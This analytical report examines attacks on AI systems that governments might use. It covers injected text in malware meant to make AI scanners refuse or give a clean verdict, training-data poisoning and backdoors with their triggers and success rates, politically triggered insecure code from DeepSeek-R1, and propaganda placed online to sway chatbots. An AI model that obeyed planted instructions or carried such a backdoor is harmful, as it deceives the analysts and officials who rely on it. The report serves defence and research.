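Anyone with a copy of the script can run it through a scanner, but such a test would show only that the scanner can be fooled. For the third level, the victim or its supplier would have to find the scanner's log from the day of the attack and show that the comment changed the outcome.

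### Criminals use the same trick

Two months before ESET's disclosure, the same idea had appeared in a campaign against software developers. Attackers had planted malicious code in some of the free Python packages that programmers download from public collections and build into their software. Researchers call the June wave of this campaign Hades. According to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), the packages contained text about biological and nuclear weapons, meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyze them. ESET adds that another security company, StepSecurity, found text telling any model that read the file to report the package as clean. In a separate incident, attackers padded a package with filler, hoping to exhaust the model's context before it reached the malicious script.

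The headline of Ferreira's (2026) report, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, presents the trick as a success. Socket, a company that studied the packages, warned only that the text can cause refusals or premature verdicts "in weak pipelines", meaning tools that pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted.

Investigators have linked the earlier waves to TeamPCP, the criminal group that Google named in its May report, and Australian police have arrested two alleged members. Attacks after 12 May 2026 are harder to attribute, because the source code of the campaign's worm leaked and anyone could reuse it. Hades is a real attack rather than a laboratory exercise, but no one has connected it to a government, so it does not reach the second level.

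An investigator who finds such text in a file therefore learns very little about who wrote it. The comment from FRUITSHELL passed between at least four actors, and UAC-0099 could have copied its trick from press coverage of Hades. In both state-linked cases, the attribution rests on other evidence, such as the accompanying malware.

### A refusal is not a clean result

When an AI tool refuses to analyse a file or crashes on it, the file should go to a person and never count as clean. BugsToday states this rule most directly. The scanner needs at least three possible results (malicious, clean and no verdict), and the ministry's mail system must hold back everything that is not clean. A GuardBreaker comment then works against its author, because it sends an analyst a file that might otherwise have passed unnoticed.

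The rule takes up staff time, and attackers can exploit that too. ESET warns that they could cause delays by steering AI agents towards steps that need human review. A security team that adopted AI because it had too many files could find its queue filling up again with files designed to be refused.

The rule also doesn't help when the model returns a confident wrong answer, which the StepSecurity text was meant to produce. For such cases, Fetterman recommends that builders keep AI in the analysis but treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. SentinelLABS goes further and advises them to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Markovic that AI analysis needs other layers behind it, such as running the file in a closed environment to see what it does, and that some of these are cheaper and more reliable than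 a complex model. ESET sells products with such layers, but the point holds because a comment cannot change what a program does when it runs.

Attackers can influence a model only through text it can read. Fetterman argues that this makes the technique always detectable, and Talos searches for such text to find new malware. Filters that look for known phrases will probably miss some cases, because attackers can reword them. But there is little reason for an ordinary invoice or software update to contain text addressed to an AI analyst, so a file with such text deserves a closer look even if the model classified it as clean.

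## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so its effects persist, whereas an injected instruction works only while it is in the model's context. But poisoning gives the attacker much less control, because they have to plant the text well before a developer trains on it, usually without knowing which model will result or which ministry will buy it.

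### From a web page to a finished model

Most of a language model's training text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers visit pages and save copies in bulk, and many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of these copies. Almost anyone can add text that crawlers may collect, by publishing a page, editing Wikipedia or commenting on someone else's article.

Next, the developer's software filters the collection. It strips out menus, removes duplicates and throws away pages that look like spam. Outsiders cannot change the filters, but some developers publish theirs, so an attacker can test a text against them before posting it.

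Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through. They took about 182,000 crawled pages and simulated the attack on saved copies, without posting anything. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the comments they planted there, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

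0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final collection has to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated commenting software. Most of the failures come from pages that have no comment section. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 attempts by the same figures, although logins and moderators would raise the number.

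The developer then pre-trains the model on the filtered text. The model predicts one token after another, and training slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each error. Few outsiders can alter the data by this point, so an attacker who missed the collection stage would need an insider at the developer or would have to break into its systems.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a way of behaving. The examples may come from contractors, public collections or the customer, as with the trade ministry's ten years of procurement files. Because the set is small, a few bad examples can be enough to change how the model behaves. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Altering 90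 of those 4,500 examples (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and with almost none that didn't.

Many developers finish training a model with human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. A dishonest rater can poison this data by choosing the worse answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data at this stage could produce harmful behaviour. A foreign intelligence service would find this data harder to poison than the open web, since it would have to recruit a rater or get its own people hired by a labelling company.

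### What the attacker can aim for

The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker wrote or altered. Some researchers measure it in documents and others in tokens, so rates from different studies are not always comparable.

An attacker's crudest aim is to degrade the model in general. The trade ministry's assistant would get worse at everything, and somebody would probably complain within a week. An attacker can also aim for a targeted error. The doctored procurement files, for example, would alter only the ratings of one owner's companies, so the assistant's average accuracy would hardly change.

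A backdoor is meant to change a model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase in a bid. The attack success rate is how often prompts containing the trigger produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. Researchers also measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, because a backdoor that often activates by accident will not stay hidden.

### The 250-document experiment

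Before October 2025, most research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption in what was then the largest pre-training poisoning experiment. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

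The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a made-up keyword as the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

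The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make a model write gibberish when the keyword appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training, whereas a backdoor that inserts flaws into computer code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

To measure the attack's effect, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the keyword and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in gibberish. If the keyword raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 for every model size tested by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

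The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no less vulnerable to the poisoning.

This changes the attacker's costs. If an attack needs a poison rate *r*, the training set has *D* tokens and a poisoned document averages *L* tokens, the attacker must get in

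*N* = *rD* / *L*

documents. Earlier work often used a rate of 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, with documents of 1,680 tokens, that comes to about 155,000 documents, and a training set ten times as large would need ten times as many. If *N* stays near 250 instead, the attacker's work does not grow with the model. A larger collection also takes in more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant the text.

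Anthropic nevertheless thinks the result helps attackers less than it might seem to, because attackers' main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could just make that page longer. Based on the estimate from Graf and colleagues, getting 250 documents into the collection could take 190,000 attempts on the web.

The poison in this experiment was also unusually easy to remove. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web pages before training removed the gibberish kind of poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

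The experiment provides less evidence about harmful behaviour, which Souly and colleagues tested only at the fine-tuning stage. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with dangerous requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But this attack requires write access to the fine-tuning data, which a person posting on the web does not have. For poisoned web text, the team tested only backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents would still be enough for models above 13 billion parameters.

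### Survival through later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that could run commands on a computer. The trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. It scored about as well as an unpoisoned model on normal tasks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

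The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. That fairly measures the risk to an office that uses the agent all day, but the success rate for a single try is lower. The attack also used far more poison than the gibberish attack did, 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts with a different, less effective trigger. Its success rate fell from 20% of prompts at the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, in a single training run. Even ten times the 250 documents used in the earlier experiment therefore produced only a weak harmful backdoor. Hu and colleagues list the 250-document experiment among those showing that poison survives later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this.

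Other evidence on whether poisoning survives later training is mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarises a 2024 study in which three of four attacks persisted through later training at a poison rate of 0.1%. Those three made models write gibberish, favour certain claims or reveal their prompts. The fourth, which made models accept harmful requests, was less persistent. Souly and colleagues found that further pre-training on clean data gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor.

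It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both results may be right, because learning a mild preference is different from learning a fixed response to a trigger. All these models are tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has published a similar test on models as large as the ones ministries buy.

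### LAION and Wikipedia in 2023

The best-known work on getting poisoned data into training sets is an older paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which describes two methods. One applies to LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million captioned pictures that developers use to train image models. Each developer downloads the pictures afresh, and by then some of the web domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which pictures it sends to later users. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images.

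The second method used Wikipedia's snapshots, the complete copies it releases on a regular schedule. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the copying software reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the software would reach an article to within about half an hour in most cases. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that.

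The team did not poison anything. They bought some expired domains to count the downloads but served no images from them. They also searched two image collections for signs that someone else had used the method, and found none.

Some of these openings have since narrowed. Six of the affected collections now publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each image, and the most popular download tool can reject any image that does not match. This check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. In one collection, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Three collections released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints at all. Wikipedia acknowledged the timing problem after the researchers reported it, but they do not mention a fix.

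The bigger change is in what developers train on. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection examined by Graf and colleagues. The first figure counts words and the second counts documents, but the drop is far too large to be explained by that difference. Common Crawl stores the text itself rather than a list of links, so buying an expired domain does not alter the copies it already holds. A state that wanted to poison a language model today would probably do better to post comments across thousands of ordinary websites than to use either method from 2023.

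### Models that agencies inherit

A ministry that wants its own model will rarely train one from scratch. It or its contractor is more likely to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and fine-tune it on official documents. The parameters are just numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. If the training data put a backdoor in the model, the ministry downloads that too. The results from Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it.

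An attacker can also alter a model's parameters directly, without changing the training data, and offer the altered model for download. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, calls this model poisoning. The Israel National Cyber Directorate and the Israeli defence ministry's research directorate, MAFAT, supported the project behind the memorandum, and both have a professional interest in the threat. Hershkovitz warns that one poisoned base model could spread errors across agencies that use it for visa screening, benefits or emergency calls. This follows from how organisations reuse models, but the memorandum gives no example of it happening.

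The closest thing to a real example may be an accident. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in its instructions that was irrelevant to the task, such as who the code was for. They tried each of 121 wordings five times on every task, for 30,250 prompts in all. A second AI model scored the security of the answers. A human checked 85 answers and found that this second model had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

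With no added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43%. The model gave 250 answers to each wording, so the Tibet figure represents 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 wordings, a few will differ from the baseline by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a full plan for the task.

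CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain names with bad things, and that association could have made the code it wrote less secure. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

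On this evidence, the flaw is not a backdoor, because nobody is known to have chosen the trigger. It still puts an agency that uses the model at risk, because an intruder can exploit insecure code whatever caused it. The wordings CrowdStrike tested included "for a government organization", but its report gives no separate result for that phrase.

The effect also carried over to another model. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta on R1's answers. This version showed largely the same biases, and they were often stronger. A contractor could therefore tell a ministry that its system was built on an American model when the system also reproduced the behaviour of a Chinese one.

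### Dormant poisoning

Hershkovitz is most worried about poison that does nothing for years. In the memorandum's account, an adversary plants a backdoor triggered by a condition that arises only in a crisis, such as a certain kind of request to a command system, rather than by a date. The model passes its tests because testers don't know to include the trigger. Agencies adopt the model, share it and build other systems on it. It then fails in a crisis, when officials rely on it most. The failure looks like an ordinary error, so the victim may not suspect an attack, let alone know whom to blame.

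Hershkovitz argues that this weakens deterrence, because a government cannot threaten to punish an attack it has not noticed. Most of the memorandum's examples are military. In the trade ministry, the trigger might be the name of an emergency procurement scheme that officials would use only during a blockade.

Research supports parts of this account. Backdoors can stay inactive until triggered, and Hu and colleagues built poisoned agents that did well on normal tests. No published case shows a planted backdoor staying inactive for years in a model that an agency was using. The attacker would have to guess how a future crisis will appear in a prompt, and the backdoor would have to survive every later round of training. Agencies also now often replace their models within a year or two. That helps less if the poisoned pages are still online, because the next model may learn from them too.

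### Testing the claim against its cases

Hershkovitz concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and offers four cases.

| Case | Who was behind it | Was a state involved? | Was the target a government system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Twitter users, who fed it abuse until it produced its own | None known | No |
| Warfarin dosing, 2018 | Researchers, who corrupted data in a controlled study | No | No |
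| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers, who altered neither | No | No |
| The Pravda network, 2014–2025 | A Russian-linked network of propaganda websites | Yes | No |

Of the four cases, only the Pravda network involved a state, and it targeted public websites and the chatbots that draw on them. None targeted a government's AI. The two research cases show that an attack is possible, but the memorandum lists both as real-world incidents. It also attributes the Wikipedia and LAION work to "technically sophisticated adversaries", although Carlini and colleagues changed no data. The attack on Tay was real, but Tay learned directly from strangers on Twitter, which made it a much easier target than a model with a filtered training set.

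The memorandum also says investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and companies aligned with states. It names none of them there, and cites only technical papers, surveys and a law journal article for the claim. Its chapter on training data is more cautious than its summary, describing attacks on the training stages as "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs".

Hershkovitz is right that poisoning is no longer hypothetical in the sense that research has shown it can work, and this was true well before 2026. But no state is known to have poisoned the training of a government's model, so that threat is still hypothetical and the evidence for it remains at the first level, shown in research. Hershkovitz points out that current methods miss most carefully designed poisoning, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. This possibility is not evidence that an attack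 has taken place, but it is a good reason for an agency to ask where its model came from.

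## Propaganda placed online to change what AI systems say

The Pravda network, the only state-backed case on Hershkovitz's list, publishes ordinary articles in enormous numbers, without hidden commands or backdoors. If the aim is to influence AI, the articles work when a chatbot passes on their claims.

### Two routes into an answer

One way propaganda can reach a model is through its training data, but an article must first get past the developer's filters. The model may then repeat the article's claim months later without naming a source.

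The other route is live search, where the chatbot retrieves web pages before it answers. An article can influence answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it. This route is easier to close because the chatbot's operator can block a website without retraining the model.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, named this tactic "LLM grooming". The term means publishing text in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) become more likely to reproduce a certain narrative or worldview. The Project was thinking mainly of text that enters training data. Others now also use the term for text that reaches models through search, which causes confusion because most of the evidence concerns search.

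A data void is a question on which little reliable text exists. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that rely on them. If no newspaper has covered an event because it never happened, a single invented report may fill the void by being the best match for the query.

### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and said it could confirm that a "Russian actor" was involved. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) adds that TigerWeb's owner used to work for a company that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government. This evidence links the network to a Russian company with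 official ties, but does not show that a Russian agency directs it.

The Pravda network uses software to copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate them, and post them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages and institutions, and it writes nothing of its own. One site covers NATO and another covers Emmanuel Macron. Links from other websites can spread the material further. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found links to the network in Wikipedia articles in several languages.

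The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The Project counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. More than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site, so a different ten could have given a very different total. The Project believes the true number is higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one for the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard reports the figure as the number of articles published in 2024, although the Project took its sample in January and February 2025.

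Hardly anyone reads the sites. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer.

### Whether the articles are meant for machines

The American Sunlight Project concludes that the sites' most likely audience is automated programs. The sites have no search function and scrolling often fails, but their builders optimized them to rank well in search engines. The sites also have a sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers collect a whole site quickly.

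But ordinary publishers also use sitemaps and optimize their pages for search engines. The Project itself lists two other possible motives, neither of which requires a chatbot. The network may be trying to saturate the web so that people come across the material somewhere, or to make a story more believable by having it appear in several places.

The Project's argument from timing is weaker. The Project dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and treats this as a clue. But NewsGuard dates it to April 2022, and the Project's own report gives early 2022 in a footnote. If either earlier date is right, the network predates ChatGPT, though its operators could have found a new use for it afterwards.

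NewsGuard treats TigerWeb's intent to influence AI systems as confirmed. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan is known for a separate set of fake local news sites, so his remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but not what TigerWeb intended.

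Another operation provides better evidence of Russian intent. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the documents set out plans for news sites, fake think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia to influence chatbots as well as people. The plans for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias were built for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them.

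So Russian propagandists do want to influence chatbots. That the Pravda network exists for this purpose is plausible but unproven.

### One third or one twentieth

In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question ("innocent"), a question that assumed the claim was true ("leading"), and a request meant to produce misinformation ("malign"), which in some cases included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. When NewsGuard asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social in Ukraine, which he had not done, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

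The 33% figure does not measure the share of answers that the Pravda network corrupted. Only 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those refuted the claim. Two of the chatbots did not cite sources, so the network may also have influenced answers that did not link to it. But Pravda copies its stories from other outlets, and a chatbot could have found the same claim there. NewsGuard's report also gives no separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, so the failure rate on neutral questions is unknown.

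In October 2025 the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). It tested 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

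All 34 links appeared in responses to ten narrow prompts. Five of these prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and the other five closely followed obscure claims in Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The remaining three prompts, which concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, arguing that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, not because anyone had groomed them.

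The data void explanation fits the links well, but it doesn't exclude grooming, because it doesn't explain why someone published the article. The study assumes that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. That might be true if the network had changed the models' training, but text planted for live search should surface exactly where there are no better sources.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could deliberately target data voids. They doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a good argument against careful targeting, but an operation that publishes so broadly will fill some voids by accident, and users get the same answer whether or not the void was targeted.

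About two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini, while nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Supporting false claims and citing poor sources seem to be partly separate problems, and blocking Pravda would address only the sourcing.

### Later audits and the choice of questions

Later audits have produced rates both below 10% and around 70%.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research group ISD, provides the clearest evidence of how much a question's wording matters. It tested four chatbots with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, for a total of 300 answers. The chatbots cited a Russian state-attributed source 11% of the time when the question was neutral, 18% when it had a pro-Russian slant, and 24% when it demanded material to support a fixed view. Only two links in all the answers led to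 the Pravda network.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% refuted them.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions deliberately chosen to target known data voids. Each model repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of the relevant answers, but that count includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Claude therefore presented a claim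 as true in roughly 20% of all the relevant answers, and Mistral in roughly 34%.

The largest audit, by contrast, found little alignment with Kremlin narratives. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a system that generates questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% of the responses aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

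| Audit | Questions | What the audit counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them on narrow claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war, with three degrees of slant | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
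| Demos, July 2026, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids | Repeating the claim, with or without doubts | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 generated from propaganda and news | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

These numbers measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Even among audits that count the same thing, the overall rate is an average over the kinds of question asked:

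overall rate = Σ (share of questions of each kind × rate for that kind)

The ISD audit asked equal numbers of three kinds of question, so its overall rate of about 18% is the plain average of 11% for neutral questions and 18% and 24% for the other two kinds. If 90% of the questions had been neutral and 5% had been of each other kind, the same chatbots' overall rate would have been 12%.

Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small sample makes a result less certain, but on its own it is as likely to make the rate too low as too high. The choice of questions, which they also criticise, is a better explanation. It also explains the gap between NewsGuard's results and the Harvard study's better than sample size does, though the different chatbots and scoring rules must have contributed too.

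### What Common Crawl contains

Most of these audits provide more evidence about search than about training. The main evidence on training is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of the Common Crawl archive. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is rapid growth from almost nothing. But a single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items, so all 40,000 articles would make up only 0.002% of it even if they appeared in the same one. DFRLab expects the articles to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy. That could happen on an obscure subject, where Pravda may supply much of the available text, but DFRLab did not test it. Developers also filter the archive and remove duplicates before training, which should reduce the influence of a network that posts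 the same story dozens of times.

To find out whether archived propaganda gets into models, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of known articles and let it continue. It chose a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, because that training hides what a model has memorised. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models had learned from Pravda.

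Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from RT, Russia's state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times, and Llama's near-exact copy is strong evidence that it was in the training data. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's articles, so being archived does not guarantee that a model will memorise a text.

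A model that can recite an RT article may still tell users that the article's claims are false. DFRLab did not ask Llama whether the laboratories existed. Its statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair if it means that the data contains state propaganda, but goes too far if it means that the Pravda network has changed which claims models present as true. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that experiment trained models to respond to a made-up trigger, not to present a false account of the war as true.

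Developers can keep some of this text out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, describes filtering out domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. The paper says its developers knew of no earlier language model trained with such filtering of Russian propaganda. The filter will need constant updating because the network keeps adding domains. The same stories also remain available from the outlets that Pravda copies.

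### China and Israel

GlassBridge is a group of connected Chinese public relations firms that spread Chinese state media content through websites under other names. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in 2024. DFRLab found many GlassBridge pages in Common Crawl, but the ones it checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

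The crawler can read press releases on the same sites because they load differently. Llama reproduced one of them almost verbatim, a release from the state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab's illustration of the release comes from PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so the model may well have learned it there. Nothing in the audit suggests that GlassBridge was built for AI, and an operator who wanted to reach language models would be unlikely to have hidden the articles from crawlers.

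Israel's effort is the easiest to document because American law requires companies that do political work for foreign governments to register. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered for work on Israel's behalf. Its filing describes a $6 million contract for a campaign against antisemitism in the United States, including websites and other content meant to affect how GPT models, the kind behind ChatGPT, frame their answers. The filing is better evidence of intent than anything known about TigerWeb, but it does not show that the content was false or that any answer changed. This was declared advocacy rather than a network of disguised sites, though a chatbot that draws on the material may not mention who paid for it.

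### From a public chatbot to a ministry

Propaganda on the open web can reach a government in several ways. An official may ask a public chatbot for background before a meeting. A government AI assistant may search the web, as GenAI.mil does, or an analyst may use AI to summarise open sources. Even an official who never opens a chatbot will see the AI summaries at the top of search results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, but these search summaries did worse.

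Some officials are also more exposed than the average user because their work involves asking narrow questions. GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that it found only on Russian state-aligned sites and considers false. Across eight attempts, Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and noted that it had found no independent confirmation. Few members of the public will ask about Volnoye, but a defence ministry analyst who follows the front line may ask about places like it every day. GDI's results are probably a better guide to that analyst's risk than the low rates in the audit by Greene and Shapiro, although the analyst should also have other sources, such as satellite images, that a member of the public lacks.

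The trade ministry also faces data voids. Suppose an official asks the assistant to look up a small shipping company that has bid for the port contract. If the press has never written about the company, a few planted articles accusing it of evading sanctions could dominate the results. The attacker would not need a network of 97 sites. When the official copies the accusation into a briefing, they may leave out any caution the assistant attached to it.

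Propaganda placed online could plausibly affect government AI systems, but no victim has been documented so far. *Russia's Pravda Network* (Asllani, 2025) warns that the network could compromise open-source intelligence gathering. *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a broader warning about Russian articles written for chatbots, issued by the commander of Ukraine's drone forces in October 2026. Neither warning is evidence that a government product has failed.

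For public chatbots, the evidence reaches the third level, a changed output. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit said that Ukrainian fighters had reportedly burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article. The video behind the story was staged. None of the audits tested an official government product or checked whether an answer was used in a briefing or a decision.

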